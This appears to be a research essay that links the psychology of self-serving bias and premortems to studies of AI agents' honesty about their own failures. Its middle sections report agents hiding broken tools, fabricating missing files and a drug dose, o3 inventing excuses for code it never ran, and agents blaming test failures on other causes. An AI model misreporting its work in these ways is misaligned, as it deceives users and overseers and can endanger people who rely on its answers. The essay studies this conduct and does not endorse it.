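Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued in 1975 that much of this pattern can be explained without a self-serving motive. People usually intend and expect to succeed, so they naturally credit their plan when the result matches it and look for whatever interfered when it doesn't. People who are improving also see their results rise with effort, which makes effort look like the cause, while people who keep failing see the same result however hard they try. Miller and Ross accepted that people take credit for success, but thought there was little good evidence that people protect themselves by denying responsibility for failure.

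Suppose a baker makes a mistake in 2 per cent of her batches, bad yeast ruins 6 per cent, and nothing else goes wrong. When a batch fails, the chance that the yeast was to blame is about 6 in 8. She should usually blame the yeast for failures and credit her method when the bread rises. A researcher who coded her explanations would find a self-serving pattern, even though she judged every batch correctly.

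The main reply is that the bias grows when failure threatens how people see themselves. In *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, Campbell and Sedikides (1999) took 14 factors that earlier experiments had varied, such as task importance and self-esteem, and classified the levels of each as high or low threat. The bias was larger under high threat. A competition doesn't change the baker's arithmetic, so if she blames the yeast more often when she bakes for one, something besides the arithmetic is causing it.

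Some factors on the list fit both accounts. One is whether people expected to succeed. An unexpected failure is more of a threat, but it is also the kind Miller and Ross say people will attribute to outside causes. The low figure for depression is ambiguous too, since depressed people may be less motivated to protect their self-image or may expect to fail more often. Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued in 1982 that both accounts were flexible enough to explain nearly any result. I think the threat evidence is still good reason to believe that motives enlarge the bias, but it can't show how much bias would remain without them.

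Company letters don't establish why managers blame circumstances for failure. Tsang notes that Bettman and Weitz's data don't clearly favour either motives or information as the explanation. In 1991, Clapham and Schwenk still described a disagreement over whether managers were trying to influence how others saw them or had a biased view themselves.

### Agents that hide a broken tool

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a real excuse for failure and found that the agents often didn't mention it, whereas an executive with such an excuse would have every reason to use it.

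The researchers built 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics, each impossible to do as asked. The agent might have to answer a question from a file when its file reader was broken, or download a report that didn't exist. The researchers counted an agent as honest if it reported the problem, or if it guessed and said it was guessing. They tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

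| What was wrong | What the researchers counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader was broken | Answered without mentioning it | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | Answered without mentioning it | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was next to it | Used the other file without disclosing it | 54% | 2.5–90% |
| There was no download tool | Didn't report the failed download | 72% | 30–97.5% |
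| The file to download didn't exist | Didn't report that | 58% | 0–82.5% |

(The last average comes from the individual models' rates. The paper gives 61 per cent.)

Some agents went further and wrote the missing file themselves. They saved it under the requested name and passed it off as the download in 22 per cent of runs without a download tool and about 45 per cent of runs where the file didn't exist. When the file didn't exist, GPT-5 often wrote a substitute, but it labelled the contents as synthetic and never passed the file off as the download.

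In at least some runs, the agent's own log contained the truth, so missing information can't explain the false account. When one agent searched for the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, its search printed "Dose found: None". The agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

The instructions contributed to the silence. Many tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves no obvious place to mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed this demand for three of the models, the rates fell from 87.5–95 per cent to 47.5–72.5 per cent. Telling the same models not to guess and to report problems cut their rates on the reading tasks from 64–83 per cent to 25–50 per cent. So the models could often report the fault when told to, though far from always.

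Guo and colleagues suggest that agents treat a tool error as a minor glitch because it arrives as one more line of text, with no instruction about what to do next. They also point to training that favours answers that look complete. The same pressure may lead agents to claim falsely that work is finished.

Self-serving people blame circumstances too much for a failure, whereas these agents left out circumstances that had caused theirs. The agents didn't need an excuse, because they gave answers that looked successful instead of admitting failure. The engineers in the "liars' club" similarly hid delays instead of explaining them. The agent study had no human participants, so it can't show what an office worker would have done with a locked file and a multiple-choice form.

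### Excuses for things that never happened

Excuses did appear when users challenged a model directly. In April 2025 the non-profit research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code in the conversations studied, but it often claimed to have run some.

In one case, o3 gave the user a large number and claimed to have checked by computer that it was prime, though it had no terminal and had run no program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a slip in copying it from its supposed terminal into the chat, and said it couldn't recover the right number because it had closed the program.

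These aren't quite self-serving explanations in the psychologists' sense, because there was no real event to explain. The excuse protected an earlier false claim. It did resemble human excuses in blaming something temporary and specific, a copying slip. The Waterloo students who finished late gave similar reasons, and they didn't blame other people significantly more either.

Transluce suggested that missing information could explain o3's answer, without any wish to save face. The software discarded o3's private reasoning after each reply, so when a user asked how it had found the number, the model had no record to consult. It had only its earlier statement that it had run a program, and if that statement was true, a copying slip was a reasonable guess. An experimenter could test this by leaving the earlier reasoning in the context and asking again.

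Transluce searched for such conversations, partly by having another model question o3 automatically. The examples therefore show that the behaviour exists, but not how common it was among ordinary users.

### Measuring credit and blame in agents

No published study seems to have measured how often an AI agent wrongly blames a tool or a user for its own mistake. The closest work measured how agents share credit and blame with a partner.

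In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played a foraging game that 764 people had also played. Each player picks one of nine locations, and the pair forages halfway between the two choices. Locations further along offer more food but a higher risk that a predator catches the pair. Afterwards, each player rates its own share of the credit or blame on a five-level scale from 0 to 1.

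People claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures. The 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, showed the same bias, but it was less than half as large, at 0.031. If the five levels are evenly spaced, the agents' bias is like moving up one level in one round out of eight, compared with one round out of three for people.

People and agents also judged failures differently. A player who chose a riskier location than their partner did more to bring on the predator, and people took this into account. Each step of extra boldness added 0.066 to the share of the blame they accepted after a capture, compared with 0.042 to the share of the credit they claimed after a success. For agents, boldness mattered less after a capture (0.036) than after a success (0.049). Bold agents therefore accepted less extra blame than bold people did, though cautious agents also shifted less blame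 onto their partners than cautious people did.

This result comes from one older model playing assigned personalities in a game, so I wouldn't generalise from the size of the bias. It does show that a model can have a self-serving bias about outcomes it helped to cause.

Evidence from programming is suggestive but incomplete. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents that add features to a program in stages, and examined 367 stages that ended with one of the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them (87.5 per cent), the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before.

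Many of these statements could be true, though 87.5 per cent would be a striking rate of blame-shifting if they were false. *ANTE* (2026) includes an example of an agent that made the same claim after checking it. The agent ran the tests without its own change, found that the same 13 still failed, and traced the failures to network errors. To find the rate of wrong blame, someone would have to run that check on all 321 stages.

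Calling a fault "pre-existing" can also be accurate but misleading, because the agent may have introduced the fault itself in an earlier stage. The agents in *FeatureArc* failed to notice earlier errors in 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed a failed one.

Agents can wrongly blame a missing tool even when they have no failure to hide. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists, among its types of avoidable failure, agents that abandon part of a job because they mistakenly believe they lack a tool for it. Guo and colleagues found the opposite case, in which the tool was missing and the agent carried on.

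A model that blames circumstances for its own failure may just be explaining it the way it would explain most people's failures. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) asked models to explain other people's results, and they tended to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to outside causes. When the person belonged to a marginalised group, the models gave less credit for success and more blame for failure.

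### Could it be poor diagnosis?

An agent may blame the wrong thing because it can't tell what went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well models find the cause of a failure from a log. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The correct answer was the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

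The best methods picked the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. People find the task hard too. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 logs and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a later method that found the right step 36.2 per cent of the time.

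Even the experts' answers are only judgments, since nobody corrected the step and ran the system again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent to the middle of its run, change only the suspected cause, and let it continue.

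Models are also poor at identifying what influenced their answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gave models outside information and checked whether it changed their answers. For some kinds of information, including tool outputs, the small model Qwen3-8B still credited the information about half the time when it had made no difference. No frontier model was accurate across all the kinds tested. A model that can't tell whether a tool's output affected its answer will have trouble judging whether the tool caused its mistake.

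Wrong blame can spread once an agent puts it in a report. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) built a simulated supply chain of six agents, planted a fault at one of the first five steps, and had each agent report where it thought the fault began. The agents repeatedly named the first step. Agents further along may have been protecting themselves, or the model may give that answer by default, whatever its place in the chain.

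A separate model then read the reports and had to find the faulty step. In the chain that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, no agent had named the right step in 59.5 per cent of cases. In those cases the auditor was right only 4.1 per cent of the time, although it found the right step 60.3 per cent of the time from the original documents. Deleting the one clause in which agents named a suspect, and leaving the rest of their reports alone, raised its accuracy to 45.2 per cent. (When the agents had named the right step, deleting the clause lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent.)

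Still, poor diagnosis should produce errors in both directions, and some evidence suggests that models look harder for faults in others' work. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, put the same wrong claim either in the model's own thoughts or in a message from elsewhere, such as the user. Models explicitly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from elsewhere, so they evidently could diagnose many of the errors they left uncorrected in their own thoughts.

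Training can also produce the opposite error, in which a model admits to faults it didn't commit. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had broken a rule or made something up, and *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the results of five tests for invented facts. The model invented something and admitted it in 39.2 per cent of cases, invented something without admitting it in 2.9 per cent, and confessed to an invention it hadn't made in 11 per cent. It therefore admitted about 93 per cent of its inventions, and falsely confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it had invented nothing.

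An experiment on wrong blame would need failures with a known cause, half from a faulty tool and half from the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the agent blames the tool for 40 of the 100 failures it caused itself, and blames itself for 10 of the 100 the tool caused. To test whether this imbalance is self-serving, the experimenter would give the same logs to a fresh copy of the model, labelled as another agent's work. If the copy wrongly blamed the tool for 37 failures and the agent for 11, nearly all of the imbalance would come from how the model reads any log, rather than from favoring its own work.

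## Premortems and looking for reasons one is wrong

In a premortem, the members of a team assume that their project has already failed, list the reasons, and change the plan to address them. People usually explain a failure after it has happened, when it is too late to save the project. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*.

Collins sets out Klein's steps in *The premortem*. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. The members then read out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until someone has recorded them all. Afterwards the manager goes through the list and strengthens the plan.

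Suppose four people plan to release a new version of a payroll program on the 29th of the month. The manager tells them that it is now three weeks later and the company has had to withdraw the new version. After a few minutes of writing, they have this list:

| Who | Why the release failed | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | It came out two days before payday, when nobody had time to deal with problems | Release on the 5th |
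| Tester | The update took nine hours on a large customer's data, because we had tried it only on small files | Rehearse on a copy of the largest customer's data |
| Developer | Only Priya knew how to restore the old version, and she was on leave | Have someone else practise restoring it |
| Support | The hosting company had a power cut | None |

Writing separately keeps the tester from simply agreeing with the manager. The announcement also makes it easier to raise a problem, because the tester is explaining a failure everyone has agreed to imagine rather than criticising a colleague's plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing software to help military planners organise air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been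 reluctant to mention.

A premortem might improve the plan, lower the team's confidence or make its forecast more accurate, and evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. Suppose the payroll team gave the release a 90 per cent chance of success before the premortem and 70 per cent after it. If nine in ten of its similar releases have gone well, the first forecast was probably better. The team can judge this from its record of past releases, as in reference class forecasting, but not from the premortem's list of reasons.

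### The 30 per cent claim

Advocates of premortems often say that they make people 30 per cent better at identifying why a project will fail. The figure comes from Klein's article, which says that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 per cent. Klein cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington for this.

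According to Collins, Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. They did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their results do not support the word "correctly".

The extra reasons that a premortem produces may be weak. Suppose that in an ordinary meeting a team would list 10 reasons a plan might fail, and in a premortem it would list 13, and four problems on each list later occur. The premortem gives the team 30 per cent more reasons to deal with but predicts no more of the problems that occur. The extra reasons could also be the most valuable ones, but only a study that checks them can show that.

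### What the trials measured

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran one of the first controlled tests of the whole premortem method in 2010. In their study, 178 university students each used one of five procedures to assess a plan for locking down a campus during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered the students' confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

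Nobody carried out the plan, so the trial can't show whether the lower or the higher confidence was more accurate. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because students could have regained confidence either by finding and fixing real weaknesses or by merely reassuring themselves.

A later trial had the same limitation. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, told 53 students about a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach, which gave everyone five days to change their email password. The students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after doing one of three tasks. Some imagined that the plan had completely failed and explained why, others did the same for complete success, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more among those who imagined failure, a statistically significant effect of 0.81 standard deviations. Imagining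 success made no clear difference compared with the unrelated task, so the fall can't have come just from imagining a future.

In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues expected groups that did a premortem to lose more confidence than people who did one alone, but they found no significant difference. (Two of the figures they give for this comparison don't match, though neither would be significant.) A trial this small could easily miss a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that one person's premortem is as good as a team's.

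The strongest evidence that premortems find better reasons comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team first learned either brainstorming or the premortem, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a torpedo a proximity fuse, which sets it off near a target. The torpedo had previously used only a contact fuse.

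Senior faculty members then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 on both. The premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project that had run into serious trouble nobody foresaw, and the premortem teams were more likely to name that trouble. This is the closest any of these trials came to checking the reasons against what actually happened. However, 101 people in teams of that size make only about 17 to 25 teams, and all the teams worked on the same case.

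EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems held for projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility, over almost eight years. The reviewers concluded that the method was much better at drawing out risks. The projects were not part of a randomised trial, so the teams that held premortems may have differed from others in their experience or attitude to risk.

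### Excuses written in advance

*Problems with Premortems* (2021) found in a series of studies that premortems reduced overconfidence but increased self-serving explanations. People blamed their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, rather than on their own skill or effort.

In the payroll example, the hosting company's power cut is a reason of this kind. The support worker may have been right to include it, but a team that listed only such reasons would become less confident without finding anything to change, and would have an excuse ready if the release failed. A leader could make this less likely by asking for at least one reason that begins with something the team did or forgot.

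Voicing doubts can also harm an institution. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in government, warn that leaks of the results to the press or Congress may weaken support for a strategy. Even news that officials held a premortem can weaken it. Some participants may also use the exercise to water down a plan, or prolong the exercise trying in vain to remove every risk, and a plan with very little risk may have little to gain. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record.

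Keeping no record protects the strategy but makes the method impossible to evaluate later, because nobody can count how many of the predicted problems occurred or check whether the worst problem was on the list.

### Considering the opposite

A premortem is an elaborate way of asking people to think of reasons they might be wrong. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested a simpler version in 1980. Their participants answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and stated how likely they were to be right. In one experiment, after choosing an answer, some people wrote down a reason that supported it and others a reason that contradicted it. Confidence moved closer to accuracy only among those who wrote a contradicting reason.

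Koriat and colleagues thought that when people choose an answer, they look for evidence that supports it and neglect evidence against it. If so, a supporting reason adds little they hadn't already considered. What If Your Strategy's *Fog-Colored Glasses* (2008), an article on business decisions, quotes the psychologist Scott Plous as saying that the most effective way to improve calibration is to stop and consider why one might be wrong.

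This experiment could measure accuracy because its questions had right answers, unlike the trials that measured confidence in a flu plan or a password plan. But better calibration doesn't necessarily mean that people got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and a habit of lowering confidence by a few points on every answer would worsen calibration on a test where people were already underconfident.

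Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked in 1984 whether a general appeal to fairness works as well as a specific instruction. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting it deters murder and one suggesting it doesn't. People usually find more faults in the study that contradicts their view. The researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

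Telling people to be unbiased didn't help, but telling them to imagine the opposite result removed the difference between the two sides. This is what one would expect if people don't notice when they're being unfair. Someone who already feels objective sees nothing to change when told to be objective, but imagining the opposite result gives them a comparison to make.

Asking people for more reasons they might be wrong can strengthen their bias. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker showed this in 2002 with hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more inevitable after learning that it happened. Participants who knew how a historical conflict had ended listed either two or ten thoughts about how it might have ended differently. Those who had to list ten saw the actual result as more inevitable. Roese (2004), in *Twisted pair*, attributes this kind of effect to how hard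 the task feels. People who struggle to think of a tenth alternative may conclude that there weren't many.

Klein's instruction to write down every possible reason for failure could have the same effect, because people might run out after four and decide that the plan is safe. But confidence fell in the premortem trials, and the finding about ten alternatives concerns judgments of past events. Asking each person for two or three reasons and then pooling them would avoid the problem with little extra effort.

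### Telling a reviewing agent to find bugs

Researchers can give a language model the same kind of instruction. In their standard instructions, Kaddour and colleagues asked an agent to estimate how likely a finished code patch was to be correct. In another version, they told the agent that its job was to find problems, such as unusual inputs that the patch didn't handle, and to report them before giving its estimate.

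Under the standard instructions, the reviewers gave 72 per cent of the failed patches at least a 70 per cent chance of success. When they had to look for bugs, that share fell to 45 per cent.

This doesn't show that they had found the bugs. A failed patch with an estimate of 80 per cent drops out of the count if the estimate falls by 12 points for any reason at all, including a general gloominess that affects good patches just as much. The way to tell is to compare how far the estimates fell on patches that worked and on patches that failed:

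| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the estimate for working patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in the estimate for failed patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| AUROC under standard instructions | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC when looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overconfidence gap when looking for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |

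Suppose GPT first gave a working patch a 76 per cent chance of success and a failed one 74 per cent. If these estimates then fell by GPT's average amounts, they would end up at 65 and 62. Both are closer to GPT's real success rate, but the two patches are almost as hard to tell apart as before. A user could get much the same result by subtracting 12 points from every standard estimate.

If Gemini started from the same two estimates, it would revise them to 71 and 56, widening the gap between the two patches from 2 points to 15. A fixed deduction would leave the gap at 2. Claude also lowered its estimates by 8 points more for failed patches than for successful ones. For these two models, looking for bugs may therefore have added information.

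The evidence that the instruction lowered estimates by different amounts for good and bad patches is suggestive at best. If the instruction lowered both equally, chance would still produce a difference as large as Gemini's about 18 per cent of the time, and one as large as Claude's about 9 per cent. The comparison included only 22 working patches from Gemini and 27 from Claude.

Telling GPT to look for bugs lowered its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, while simply rescaling the standard estimates lowered it to 0.01. But rescaling needs a record of outcomes, which a team that has just started using an agent doesn't have. That team can still tell the reviewer to look for bugs.

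### What the extra scrutiny costs

Reviewers who looked for bugs averaged 23.4 steps and 52 cents per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and 23 cents for the standard review. The extra 29 cents is small if it prevents a bad release. But these reviewers also did nearly twice as much work, so some of the improvement for Claude and Gemini might have come from reading more code rather than from looking for bugs. An experimenter could separate the two effects by requiring a standard reviewer to take just as many steps.

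Sometimes looking for bugs clearly helped. One failed patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, added a plausible line meant to make a new identifier appear in search results. The standard reviewer gave it 85 per cent. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, saw that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25 per cent. With another failed patch, looking for bugs made little difference. The standard reviewer gave it 92 per cent, and the reviewer looking for bugs mentioned only minor concerns and gave it 85.

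A more pessimistic estimate can be less informative. Kaddour and colleagues also combined GPT's estimate from before the work with its standard estimate from afterwards. Always taking the lower of the two reduced the calibration error to 0.32, almost as much as looking for bugs did. Always taking the higher one increased overconfidence to 44 points but raised the AUROC to 0.68, the best result for GPT in the study, though with 35 successes this improvement could be luck.

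Asking for criticism can also damage correct work. Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and others in which models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback often gave worse answers afterwards. They also cite work by Stechly and others in which models did much worse on planning problems when they criticised their own plans. This kind of damage can happen when an agent rewrites its code after every criticism, but not when a reviewer only estimates a probability.

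The bug-finding instruction leaves open whether the patch has failed, whereas a premortem instruction would state that the hidden tests had failed and ask why. This might make a reviewer less ready to approve, but it might also lead the model to invent faults, just as the version of GPT-5 trained to confess sometimes confessed to making things up when it hadn't. An experimenter could give both instructions for the same patches, with the same number of steps, and check the reasons against the tests that actually failed. This would measure how much a premortem improves the ability to identify the correct reasons for a failure, as Klein's 30 per cent figure was supposed to do.

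### Adding the word "Wait"

An even smaller prompt helped in Tsui's tests of the self-correction blind spot, in which models correct an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. "But" and "However" reduced it less.

If the average blind spot of 64.5 per cent shrank by that proportion, it would fall to about 7 per cent. A model that reached the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error would then reach it about 74 per cent of the time after its own error, up from 28 per cent.

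Some models improved so much that they nearly matched reasoning models. These are average accuracies after an error in the model's own reply:

| Model | No prompt | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |

(Qwen3-32B's counterpart is the same model with its reasoning mode switched on.)

Like a premortem, the word "Wait" gives the model a reason to look for a mistake without saying what the mistake is. But Tsui knew that every reply contained an error and put the word right after it. A user doesn't know which replies are wrong, and would have to add "Wait" to correct ones too. Its value would then depend on how many right answers the model abandoned as well as how many wrong ones it fixed, so a useful test would include both kinds of reply.

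The remedy may also do little for current agents. Reasoning models had only a small blind spot in these tests, and sometimes corrected their own errors more often than the user's. Most of the agents that overclaim or overrate their patches elsewhere in the evidence are reasoning models. The models Tsui tested also missed most of their own real mistakes even when a user appeared to have made them, and a prompt to think again can do little if the model doesn't recognise the error.

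### Review in a new conversation

The work can also be checked by a reviewer who has no earlier reply to be consistent with. For a language model, this only requires a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues used new conversations as the baseline for measuring self-attribution bias, and GPT-5 judged its own patches more accurately in them than in the conversation where it had written the patches.

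Longer reasoning was not a reliable substitute, but it weakened the bias in some cases. Khullar and colleagues think it may do so because a long stretch of reasoning makes the original patch look less like the model's own.

They also told the model in the new conversation to judge the patch objectively or fairly, and the ratings hardly moved. This resembles the failed appeal to be unbiased in the death penalty experiment, but the experiments differ because the ratings in a new conversation had little self-attribution bias to remove. A closer test would make the appeal in the original conversation and compare it with asking the model how it would rate the patch if the tests had just failed.

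Developers have a practical reason to ask follow-up questions in the original conversation, which takes less computation because the system can reuse stored results for text it has already processed. In a new conversation, the system has to process the patch and any supporting material from the beginning. Khullar and colleagues think the saving probably isn't worth the worse ratings, but they base this judgment on short conversations.

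A new conversation also doesn't remove the more general leniency. The reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were all fresh instances, and even when told to look for bugs, they gave estimates that were 20 to 40 points too high. Moving the work to a new reviewer and asking the reviewer to find faults in it are therefore complementary remedies, but together they weren't enough on those tasks.

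What the new reviewer receives also affects its review. If the agent writes a summary claiming that all 100 files were fully reviewed, the reviewer starts with the same false information as the user. If the reviewer receives only the patch, it won't see any doubts the agent wrote down while working. Software could avoid both problems by copying the patch and the relevant parts of the transcript into the new conversation, without letting the agent choose what to include.
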